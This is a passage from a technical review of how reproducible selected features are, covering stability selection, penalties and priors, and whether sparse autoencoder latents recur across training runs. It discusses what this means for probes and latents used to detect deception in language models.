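Shah and Samworth also drop both of the assumptions about the selector. In exchange, their bound covers a different set of features. Choose a probability θ, and call a feature "low-probability" if the selector picks it with probability at most θ on a fresh sample half the size of the dataset. For thresholds above ½, the expected number of low-probability features that the method keeps is at most

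θ/(2π − 1) × (expected number of low-probability features picked on one half)

For example, if the selector picks 50 of 1,000 features, the average selection probability is 0.05. With θ = 0.05 and π = 0.6, the method keeps at most a quarter as many features with below-average selection probability as a single run on half the data.

In the example with 16,384 latents, this bound is again 0.19, but it now applies to latents that the selector picks less often than average, whether or not they are relevant. It doesn't cover an irrelevant latent that the selector picks on 90% of samples. This guarantee is weaker than the original but more realistic, because resampling can only measure how often a selector picks a feature.

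The bound still requires independent examples, so texts that share a topic or template should stay in the same half, as with split-half agreement.

Shah and Samworth prove a matching limit on how many high-probability features the method misses, but it applies only to thresholds below ½, so no single threshold has both guarantees.

They also tighten the original bound. The step that uses Markov's inequality allows for a worst case in which the share of splits where both halves pick a feature is either zero or exactly 2π − 1. In their simulations, the distribution of this share had a single peak and tailed off smoothly. Assuming a single peak lowers the bound for the 16,384 latents from 0.19 to 0.07 with 50 splits. A researcher can then lower the threshold and keep more features at the same guaranteed error rate. The assumption is plausible, but one can't prove it for a particular selector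 and dataset.

### Near-duplicates split the vote

Stability selection can discard the most useful information in a dataset if several features carry it. Suppose two latents are active on nearly the same texts and predict the label equally well. The lasso usually picks just one of them on each half of the data, so their selection probabilities add up to about 1 and both may fall below the threshold. With more near-duplicates, each is selected less often.

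Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that the lasso behaves this way in a simple case where two features are slightly noisy copies of the same unobserved variable. They also simulated datasets with 200 examples and 100 features. Ten features were noisy copies of an important variable, each correlated 0.9 with it, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any one of the copies would have been the best single feature for prediction, but in the dataset they show, the copies had lower selection probabilities than many of the weak features. Over 1,000 such datasets, models built from the most stable features predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes.

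On average over datasets, two equally good near-duplicate features are each selected in half of the random halves of the data. In any one dataset, the split is usually less even, because one feature happens to fit the labels better and also fits better in most of the halves. Under the normal approximation, each feature's selection probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across datasets.

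A stricter threshold can therefore make the selected features less reproducible. In the earlier example with 20 pairs of near-duplicates, a single lasso run picks 20 features and two runs share 10. With a threshold of 0.6, one member of a pair passes in 80% of cases, so stability selection keeps 16 features, and two teams with separate datasets share 6.4 of them on average, or 40%. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps 4 features and the teams share 0.4, or 10%.

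Faletto and Bien's solution, cluster stability selection, calculates selection probabilities for groups of similar features. The researcher first supplies the groups, for example by grouping latents whose activity has a correlation above 0.9. A group's selection probability is the share of halves of the data on which the selector picks at least one of its members. In the example with 20 pairs, every pair gets a selection probability of 1, so two teams agree completely about which pairs matter.

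If a group passes, the method replaces it with a weighted average of its members, which can give more weight to those the lasso picked more often. Averaging reduces noise. If ten features each have a correlation of 0.9 with an unobserved variable and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.99 with it. Faletto and Bien report that the method gave better predictions and more stable selections than competing methods in simulations and on genetic data. They also prove versions of the earlier error bounds that apply to groups.

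Larger groups can get more votes simply because they contain more latents. If the selector picks each irrelevant latent on 0.3% of halves, a group of 50 irrelevant latents could get a vote on up to 15% of halves. That is far below any sensible threshold, but it means that irrelevant groups of different sizes aren't exchangeable. If a group contains both a relevant latent and a similar irrelevant one, the method can't identify which one accounts for the group's votes. Another approach is to use a selector whose penalty keeps correlated features together.

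### Learned features must first be aligned

Counting how often a selector picks a feature requires the feature to keep its identity between runs. Genes do, but the latents of a retrained dictionary don't. Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, addressed this problem for neural networks that process images. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the network on 20 resampled versions of one part of the data, which gives 20 sets of learned features.
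2. Reduce each set to a few dimensions, and rotate the sets so that they match a common average as closely as possible. This is called a Procrustes analysis.
3. Run stability selection on the rotated features, using examples that the networks did not learn from.

The third step uses separate examples because features would otherwise look more important than they are.

Sankaran tested the procedure on 10,000 simulated images of cells. Known properties, such as the number and size of the cells, completely determined the outcome to predict. In all of the networks, each property affected many learned features, and each learned feature reflected several properties.

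The experiment compared a convolutional network trained to predict the outcome, an autoencoder trained only to compress the images, and a baseline that used random image patches as filters and needed hardly any training. The baseline's features were the most stable across runs, and the convolutional network's were the least stable. But the selector picked the convolutional network's features most often, presumably because they had been optimised for the outcome. How consistently a network learns a feature is a separate question from how consistently that feature predicts something. Features can also be stable without much learning, as the baseline's were.

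Sankaran's results also depended on how the images were split between training the networks and stability selection. Training on 15% of the images produced features that were very unstable and had little connection to the outcome. Training on 90% may have produced better features, but it left only 10% of the images for stability selection, which then selected fewer features. Stability selection selected the most features when the images were split evenly.

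The rotation is a drawback for interpreting individual latents, because a rotated feature mixes the original features and may be stable even though no single latent is. One-to-one matching would keep the latents intact, but any latent without a good match would not be counted. None of the experiments above used a language model's activations, so error and recovery rates for latents could be quite different.

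### Stable but wrong

Resampling can't remove a misleading feature if the selector picks it on every half of the data. Nouraie and colleagues studied one kind of misleading feature, an irrelevant one that the lasso substitutes for several relevant ones. Their method, 2D stability selection, adds random noise to every feature value before each fit. It repeats this at several noise levels and keeps the features whose selection frequency, averaged across those levels, is high.

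If each feature value gets independent noise of variance ν², a prediction with weights wⱼ gets extra noise of variance ν²Σwⱼ². This adds (ν²/2)Σwⱼ² to the average loss (half the squared error), which is exactly a squared penalty of strength ν². A lasso fitted to the noisy features therefore behaves, on average, like an elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the lasso's own. As the noise increases, selection depends less on how features combine and more on each feature's own correlation with the label.

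Nouraie and colleagues tested this with 1,000 features, five of them relevant. Each misleading feature overlapped with all five relevant ones. The table shows the results with 400 examples, over 200 simulated datasets for each combination of row and column. "Misled" is the share of datasets in which the method kept a misleading feature, and "exact" is the share in which it kept all five relevant features and no others.

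| Method | One misleading feature: misled | One misleading feature: exact | Five misleading features: misled | Five misleading features: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability selection with the lasso | 73.0% | 26.5% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| 2D stability selection | 5.0% | 68.0% | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Stability selection with an elastic net | 2.0% | 79.5% | 2.5% | 78.0% |

Ordinary stability selection was misled more often when it had more data. With one misleading feature and 100 examples, it was misled in only 16.5% of datasets. Adding noise largely solved the problem, but an elastic net without noise did so at least as well overall and recovered the right features more often. Nouraie and colleagues conclude that, for the lasso, the squared penalty produces the improvement and the randomness isn't needed. With 200 examples and one misleading feature, adding noise reduced exact recovery from 21.0%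 to 4.5% because the method also lost relevant features.

The success also depends on the misleading feature having almost no correlation with the label in the simulation. This happened because the feature overlapped with relevant features whose effects on the label almost cancelled out. A selector that relies more on individual correlations therefore drops it. In the three-feature example, by contrast, x₃ has a correlation of 0.92 with the label when the label has no noise, higher than that of either relevant feature. Adding noise in that example makes the selector's mistake worse, according to Nouraie and colleagues' formula.

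The confounds that matter most for probes are usually of this second sort. If the deceptive replies in a dataset are longer than the honest ones, a latent that responds to length will correlate strongly with the label on every half of the data, so its selection probability will be close to 1. Complementary pairs, clusters and added noise don't change this, and a larger dataset from the same source only makes the result more certain.

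Resampling helps filter out a confound only if some of the halves lack it. If a dataset combines ten framing prompts, a team can draw five prompts at a time, with all their examples, instead of drawing examples individually. A latent that predicts the label under only one of the prompts would then have a selection probability of about 0.5 at most and fall below the threshold. If all the examples come from a single prompt, every half will contain any confound specific to that prompt.

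## Structured priors, penalties and averaging

Stability selection leaves the selector unchanged and counts how often it picks each feature across subsamples. Another approach is to build an assumption about which weights are plausible into the selector, such as that two nearly identical features should get nearly equal weights. The weights then depend less on chance differences between samples. However, a false assumption can increase agreement between runs just as much as a true one.

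### Two near-duplicates under four penalties

Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and predict the label equally well. In team A's sample, their correlations with the label happen to be 0.22 and 0.20. In team B's sample they are 0.20 and 0.22. Chance easily produces such a difference with a few hundred examples. Each team fits a linear regression by minimizing half the average squared error plus one of these penalties:

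- **Lasso:** α Σ |wⱼ|
- **Elastic net:** α Σ |wⱼ| + (λ/2) Σ wⱼ²
- **Group lasso:** α Σ √m_g ‖w_g‖, where w_g contains the weights of the m_g features in group g
- **Graph penalty:** α Σ |wⱼ| + (λ/2) Σ (wᵢ − wⱼ)², where the second sum covers pairs of features that the researcher has linked

With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, and with the two latents forming one group or one linked pair, the results are:

| Penalty | Team A's weights | Team B's weights | Cosine |
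|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.120 and 0 | 0 and 0.120 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.047 and 0.028 | 0.028 and 0.047 | 0.88 |
| Group lasso | 0.062 and 0.051 | 0.051 and 0.062 | 0.98 |
| Graph penalty | 0.061 and 0.052 | 0.052 and 0.061 | 0.99 |

If the lasso gave both latents positive weights, the best weights would differ by 0.02/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4 and add up to (0.42 − 2α)/(1 + 0.95) = 0.11. Two positive numbers can't differ by more than their sum, so the lasso sets one weight to zero and drops that latent. The elastic net adds λ to both denominators, which divides the difference by 21 but the sum by only 1.5. The difference is then smaller than the sum, so both weights can be positive.

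The group lasso penalizes the length of each group's weight vector. Because the length isn't squared, the penalty still has a sharp corner at zero, so it can drop a whole group. If it keeps a group, it normally gives every member some weight. The graph penalty shrinks the difference between two linked features' weights without shrinking their sum. Both penalties require specifying which features belong together, which the elastic net doesn't. If two linked features affect the label in opposite directions, the graph penalty wrongly pulls their weights toward each other.

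### Penalties as prior beliefs

In a Bayesian analysis, the assumption is a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before seeing the data. The most probable weights after seeing the data minimize the loss minus the logarithm of the prior. A normal prior centered on zero gives the L2 penalty, and a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives the lasso.

Statisticians have designed other priors for cases where most features are useless. Under a spike-and-slab prior, each weight is exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise comes from a wide normal distribution (the slab). Fitting the model gives the probability that each feature has a nonzero weight. The horseshoe prior gives each weight a normal distribution with standard deviation τλⱼ. A small τ pulls all the weights towards zero. Each λⱼ comes from a half-Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces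 very large values, so a strong feature can keep nearly its full weight.

If two features are identical, a spike-and-slab analysis divides the probability evenly between them in every sample, which is more informative than the lasso's arbitrary choice. Near-duplicates are harder to handle. Suppose two features each have a true correlation of 0.2 with the label and 0.95 with each other. A chance difference of one standard deviation between their measured correlations with the label splits the probability about 66 to 34 with 100 examples and about 89 to 11 with 1,000, and a second sample may well favor the other feature. This arbitrary preference grows stronger with more data because the chance difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, while the weight of evidence per unit of difference grows in proportion to the sample size. It stops growing only once there are enough examples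 to show that both features together predict better than one, which takes roughly 10,000 or more here.

### Penalties on hospital records

In *Stabilizing Linear Prediction Models using Autoencoder*, Gopakumar, Tran and colleagues (2016) compared several of these penalties by predicting which heart failure patients would return to an Australian hospital within six months. The models used 3,338 features, such as diagnoses, procedures and lab results. They fitted each model to 500 bootstrap samples. For each of the 50 top features, they divided the average weight by its standard deviation across the samples, and they considered the feature reliably identified if the ratio was above 1.96.

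The lasso reliably identified 3 of the 50 features, the elastic net identified 21, and a graph penalty that linked related medical codes identified 24. Gopakumar and colleagues' models identified all 50. These models use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. They restrict the prediction weights to the form Wᵀu, where W contains the compression weights and u has one entry per compressed number. The most accurate model used 20 compressed numbers, so the weights of hundreds of features had only 20 degrees of freedom for a given W.

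None of this made the predictions better. The best AUROC was 0.65, and Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method did not improve classification.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The autoencoder models used a lasso penalty five times as strong as the baseline models' penalty. The most stable version, which also learned from the records of diabetes patients, could use only the 558 features both groups shared and kept 412 of them, so it hardly selected at all. More importantly, forcing the weights into 20 combinations reduces the variation of every weight, so a useless feature that often occurs with useful ones also gets a steady nonzero weight. The result is good evidence that the penalty reduces variation, but not that all 50 features matter.

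Assumptions about groups of features can also make a selector miss relevant ones. Castel, Zhao and Thoresen (2024), in *Comparison of the LASSO and Integrative LASSO with Penalty Factors (IPF-LASSO) methods*, combined stability selection with a lasso that has a separate penalty for each of two groups of features. In simulated datasets of 100 examples, separate penalties found more relevant features than a single penalty when a group of 100 features contained all 20 relevant ones and a group of 1,000 contained none. Separate penalties found fewer when two groups of 1,000 features had 10 relevant ones each, even though the procedure could have chosen equal penalties. Both methods made very few false selections in either case, so a researcher could not have detected the loss from the rate of false selections.

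### Averaging genes and pooling patients

Another way to use known groups is to average related features before selecting any. If the noise in m features has equal variance and pairwise correlation c, the variance of the noise in their average is (1 + (m − 1)c)/m times that of a single feature. For 50 features and c = 0.1, the ratio is about 12%.

Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability*, replaced 22,215 individual gene measurements with averages over 5,414 sets of genes that earlier research had grouped. They ranked the genes, and then the gene sets, separately in each of five breast cancer datasets. No gene appeared in all five lists of top-ranked genes until the lists were about 130 genes long, but the lists of gene sets had members in common even when they were shorter than 10. Genes and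 gene sets predicted prognosis about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.7 at best when a classifier trained on one dataset was tested on another.

The agreement among the five datasets is less impressive than it looks, because the ten top-ranked sets probably have many genes in common. Each set consists of genes that are active alongside a particular gene, and all ten sets are associated with cell division. The datasets may therefore have agreed on only a single biological process.

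*Pooling breast cancer datasets has a synergetic effect on classification performance* (van Vliet, Reyal and colleagues, 2008) seems to contradict this result. Van Vliet and colleagues selected genes from each of six datasets, then checked which known gene sets were overrepresented on each list. On average, two lists shared 1.8% of their genes but less than 1% of their overrepresented gene sets. The order of the steps probably explains the difference. Averaging before selection removes noise that would otherwise affect the selection, whereas van Vliet and colleagues looked for gene sets in lists that noise had already affected.

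Van Vliet and colleagues got better agreement between gene lists by pooling patients from several datasets. Lists from two separate pairs of datasets shared 8.1% of their genes, and lists from two separate groups of three shared 13.1%. Classification errors on a seventh dataset also tended to fall as they pooled more datasets. Pooling requires no assumption about which genes belong together, but it assumes that the datasets are about the same thing. Gene sets related to sugar metabolism were overrepresented in only one dataset, and no longer overrepresented after pooling. They regard these gene sets as false positives for breast cancer in general, though pooling would also hide a real effect that exists in only one group of patients.

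### Averaging over resamples and models

If pooling more data isn't possible, a team might resample the data it has and average the results. For a difference in means this is pointless. The average over all random halves of each class is exactly the difference in means of the full dataset, noise included. Van Vliet and colleagues prove a similar result for ranking genes by signal-to-noise ratio. In their simulations, ranking genes by how often they made the top of the list in random subsamples was actually worse than ranking them once on all the data. (This doesn't contradict the guarantees for stability selection, which limit false selections and don't concern the order of the ranking.)

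Averaging helps a method that makes abrupt choices, such as the lasso. Suppose it always picks one of two equally good near-duplicates and gives it the same weight. If two teams each fit it once, the cosine between their weight vectors is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 0.5 on average. If each team instead averages the weights over many random halves of its data, both features usually get some weight, and the expected cosine rises to 0.78. It doesn't reach 1 because each team's full sample still favors one of the two features by chance.

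What a neural network learns during training is also somewhat arbitrary. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers five times from random starting weights and scored how much each pixel affected the output. The scores from different runs agreed poorly. Averaging each run's scores over all its training epochs (passes through the data) increased agreement a lot for handwritten digits, but only a little for photographs.

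They then tested whether averaging also finds the right features, using simulated datasets in which 25 of 500 features mattered. To limit false selections, they compared each feature with an artificial copy that imitates its correlations with other features but has no connection of its own to the outcome. The single model with the lowest validation loss found 52.7% of the relevant features. Averaging the scores of 500 models raised this to 55.9% when they chose the models with the lowest losses, and to 60.0% when they favored those whose scores had the most statistical influence.

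Averaging models without first choosing among them can give worse results. In a dataset on Alzheimer's disease with 7,596 features, the single best model selected 46 features, the two averages of chosen models selected 60 and 61, and the average over all models selected only 8. Gyawali and colleagues attribute the low count to the many bad models produced during training. They also warn against settling for "stable but inconsequential features".

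### Applying these ideas to probes

The simplest structural assumption for a probe is that the concept lies in a small part of activation space, such as the leading principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The earlier example had 4,096 dimensions, equal noise in each and 50 examples per class. Without this assumption, two teams' difference-in-means directions in that example have an agreement of 0.09, and each probe is 72% accurate.

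Now suppose both teams restrict their probes to the same 100 directions. If these contain the whole difference between the true class means, agreement rises to 0.80 and accuracy to 96%. If they contain only 10% of its squared length, agreement still rises, to 0.29, but accuracy falls to 63%. The cosine with the true direction also falls, from 0.30 to 0.17, so the probes agree more with each other even though both are further from the right answer. With real principal components, the gain in agreement would be smaller, because the leading components contain a large share of the noise. These figures don't measure whether a probe on chosen components transfers to new kinds of deception.

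Researchers often check a direction's stability by refitting it on bootstrap samples and comparing each result with the direction from the full dataset. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), directions for moral concepts such as care and sanctity had average cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the other ten. The paper uses 0.80 as its threshold for stability and advises caution about the early layers.

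That threshold is lower than it seems, because bootstrap samples inherit the noise of the original examples. For a difference in means whose agreement between independent samples is r, the expected cosine with the full-data direction is

1/√(2 − r)

The formula gives a cosine of 0.71 for pure noise (r = 0). A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an agreement of only 0.44 between independent samples, and a cosine of 0.74 to 0.17. The formula is only a rough guide for logistic probes.

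A different approach treats the choice of neurons as random. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023) looked for the neurons in multilingual BERT that best predict grammatical properties such as number and gender. Each activation has 768 neurons, so even adding them one at a time, up to 50, would require training about 37,000 probes. Instead, they trained one probe on random subsets of neurons, setting the rest to zero. They started from a prior that makes every subset equally likely and learned during training which neurons to draw more often.

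Randomly dropping neurons during training has much the same effect as a squared penalty. If a linear regression keeps each neuron with probability q, the average squared error contains the extra term q(1 − q) Σ wⱼ²xⱼ², which favors spreading weight over neurons that can substitute for each other. A probe trained this way outperformed an ordinary linear probe on at least 95% of the random subsets of each size. But it uses the same weights for every subset, and on six properties, with 50 random neurons, it captured 21% of the information about the label, compared with 36% for a probe retrained on each subset.

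Stańczak and colleagues compared the selected neurons between languages, not between runs. For grammatical number, the top 30 neurons for English, Russian, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic overlapped more than expected by chance. This is encouraging because the texts differ between languages, but it doesn't show how much one language's list would change with a new sample.

A fully Bayesian probe returns a distribution over classifiers. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses this distribution to separate two reasons for an uncertain prediction, a lack of training examples and a concept that the model represents unclearly. Uncertainty from a lack of examples should be high for cases on which retrained probes disagree, which would make it useful for a monitor. However, little or no published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to check this,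 or to report agreement between runs for any Bayesian activation probe. Work on regularizing sparse autoencoder dictionaries is further along. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders across random seeds.

### Stable is not the same as correct

A procedure that ignores the data reproduces perfectly, and strong priors come close to this. Suppose each team in the 4,096-dimensional example takes a weighted average, with 10% of the weight on its own difference in means and 90% on a starting vector that both teams believe in. The starting vector is either exactly right or perpendicular to the truth (with the same length):

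| Starting vector | Agreement between teams | Cosine with true direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.30 | 72% |
| Right | 0.91 | 0.95 | 97% |
| Wrong | 0.89 | 0.10 | 58% |

Agreement is nearly the same under the right prior and the wrong one, but accuracy on new texts differs clearly. A team that reports only agreement could therefore make a nearly useless probe look very successful.

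Statisticians describe this as a trade between variance and bias. If ŵ is the estimated weight vector and w* the true one, then

E‖ŵ − w*‖² = tr(Cov(ŵ)) + ‖E(ŵ) − w*‖²

The first term is the variance between samples, which *α-TCAV* (2026) uses to define a concept vector's variability. The second is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible samples. A penalty or prior reduces the variance and usually increases the squared bias. This is often worthwhile with 50 examples, because the variance is large, but may not be with 50,000, because the variance would be small anyway and a strong penalty would still add bias.

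The total squared error is still a poor guide for choosing a probe. It falls from 164 with no prior to 28 with the wrong prior, because shrinking a very noisy vector reduces its error even if the result points in a useless direction. Accuracy on held-out texts is a more direct test, so a stability figure should always come with an accuracy figure.

The held-out texts must also differ from the training texts in whatever might mislead the probe. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports directions for chemical properties in a network trained on molecules. When the researchers refitted these directions on 100 bootstrap samples, nearly all had a median cosine close to 1 with the original, both before and after the influence of known confounds was removed from the properties. High stability therefore could not show whether a direction depended on the confounds, and they warn against reading it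 that way. Changing the source of the data is a harder test. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept, learned from different datasets, had low cosine similarity.

Sometimes even good held-out data isn't enough to determine which features matter. In the example with two near-duplicate latents, putting all the weight on one predicts almost as well as dividing it between both. The graph penalty makes the even split reproducible, but the split comes from the penalty, not the data. Teams that use the same penalty will agree on it, while a team that links different features may get a different answer that is equally stable and accurate. Repeating the analysis with a different but equally reasonable prior is therefore a better test than more resampling with the same prior.

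## Sparse autoencoder features across training runs

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random seed even when the training examples stay the same, unlike the direction learned by a penalized logistic probe. Two autoencoders with different seeds can train on the same billions of tokens in the same order and learn dictionaries in which most latents have no close counterpart in the other. More data reduces this mismatch but doesn't necessarily remove it, because many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well.

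### Why the seed matters

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a list z with one entry per latent, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, scaled to length one, and the corresponding entry of z is how strongly the latent is active. Training looks for the weights that minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ

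on average over the training tokens. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second term is an L1 penalty that keeps most entries at zero. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty. Their σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

This loss is not convex. If it were, the average of two best solutions would also be a best solution. Swapping latents 1 and 2 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the original and swapped dictionaries are equally good. But averaging the two dictionaries makes both latents point in the same direction, halfway between the original two, and the reconstruction gets worse. Training can therefore reach different solutions depending on its initialization.

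One-to-one matching corrects for differences in the order of latents, but dictionaries can differ in other ways. Suppose some activations vary only within a plane, at angles between −10 and 10 degrees from some axis. Autoencoder A has two latents in this plane, at −20 and 20 degrees, and autoencoder B has two at −70 and 70 degrees. Each autoencoder can reconstruct any of these activations perfectly by adding positive multiples of its two latents. Yet the best matching pairs latents that are 50 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.64. Under the usual threshold of 0.7, A and B share no latents, although their latents span the same plane.

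The TopK loss with k = 2 is the same for A and B, but the L1 penalty is 2.7 times as large for B. If the latents are at −φ and φ degrees, an activation of length 1 at angle ψ needs entries that add up to cos ψ / cos φ. The penalty therefore falls as the latents move closer together, until they reach the edges of the data at −10 and 10 degrees. This may be one reason why dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty often agree better across seeds.

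### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of one feedforward network in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the autoencoders differed only in their random starting weights.

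Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is its direction in the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose matched the two runs' latents one-to-one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the runs shared 42% of their latents. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

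Training more autoencoders continued to produce new latents. With nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and this share was falling slowly as runs were added.

Many of these unmatched latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

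Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token both reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK ones. However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent. Differences in the number of dead latents, which are never active, might explain part of the conflict.

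### Which latents come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each latent reappears across runs, whereas comparing only two runs shows just whether it has a counterpart. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For every latent in one run, they calculated the fraction of the other 95 runs that had a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. This fraction estimates the latent's reappearance probability, with a standard error of at most about 0.05.

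The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In this setup, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but it comes from a different model, a dictionary half the size, and a rule that does not use the encoder vectors.

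To compare how much stable and unstable latents contribute, the researchers set some of each to zero and measured the effect. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely reduced the explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. It also had only a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more harm.

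Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Given only the description, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable, but many still got high scores for their descriptions. The training procedure can therefore produce latents with convincing descriptions even from a model that has learned nothing, but it doesn't produce high stability from just any activations.

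### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

If an unstable latent is missing from a second run, that run may still cover the same region of activation space with other latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this. A logistic classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one run worked almost as well in other runs, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.2 for flagging every latent. The main directions along which unstable latents varied in one run accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as for those of the first run.

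However, the shared region is large. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 60–65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Part of this gap may arise because there are fewer unstable latents, since a smaller set of random vectors also has a lower effective dimension. A subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of random latents, so the overlap is weaker evidence than a match between two planes would be.

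To test whether a shared subspace could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that figure. If each run had 20 latents at random angles in the plane, nearly every one would lie within 45 degrees of a latent in any other run and so count as a match. A probability of 0.25 is about what would be expected if the other run had a single latent in the plane. The learned latents must therefore either be few or point partly out of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents, not that it accounts for all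 of them in real models.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues interpret a dictionary as a core of latents that reappear individually across runs, surrounded by latents that reappear only as a region. The measurements are consistent with both views. Researchers who claim that a particular latent detects deception should treat it as arbitrary until it has reappeared in other runs, but they could rely on latents that never reappear individually if they only need the region.

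The core of features that recur across runs may be a smaller part of the dictionaries that researchers train on large models. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew, and it was lowest for the largest model. The detailed evidence that the core accounts for most of a dictionary's performance comes from GPT-2, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents.

### More data and crowded neighborhoods

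In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of latents that match the reference under Paulo and Belrose's rule. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. The last column counts all latents whose encoder and decoder vectors are paired with the same reference latent, regardless of cosine similarity.

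| Training tokens | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: shared | BatchTopK: same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% | 67% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% | 80% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% | 83% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens and only modestly worse at 5 million. As with probes, a team that stops when performance levels off will stop well before the features stabilize.

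The runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared probably weren't independent. Two of their three example pairs of matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely with many thousands of latents unless both runs had started from the same weights. If they did, the table isolates the effect of data, and runs with different seeds would agree less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that runs with less data converge to the same features as runs with more, if training reaches the best solution and all best solutions contain the same features. The plane example violates the second condition for TopK. This fits the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained on up to 10 billion tokens and saw the share of unstable latents fall at first, then level off at about 8%.

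Predicting from one run which latents will reappear in others would take less compute than training more autoencoders. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried this with TopK autoencoders on Pythia 70M in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. It separated stable from unstable latents with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent is active. Combining six such statistics raised the AUROC to 0.869. This task is easier than predicting the stability of every latent, because they left out latents that reappeared in some of the other runs but not all.

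Lim and colleagues found that the crowded latents were the stable ones. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation. Matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. This suggests that crowded latents weren't passing the threshold by matching neighbors of their true counterparts. Crowding is also different from lying in a low-dimensional subspace, since latents can be confined to a few hundred dimensions and still have no close neighbors.

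A classifier fitted on Pythia 70M scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, almost as high as the 0.852 scored by one fitted on Pythia 160M itself. On GPT-2, the Pythia 70M classifier scored 0.772 when Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's averages and spreads. Without the rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than chance.

### What stability costs

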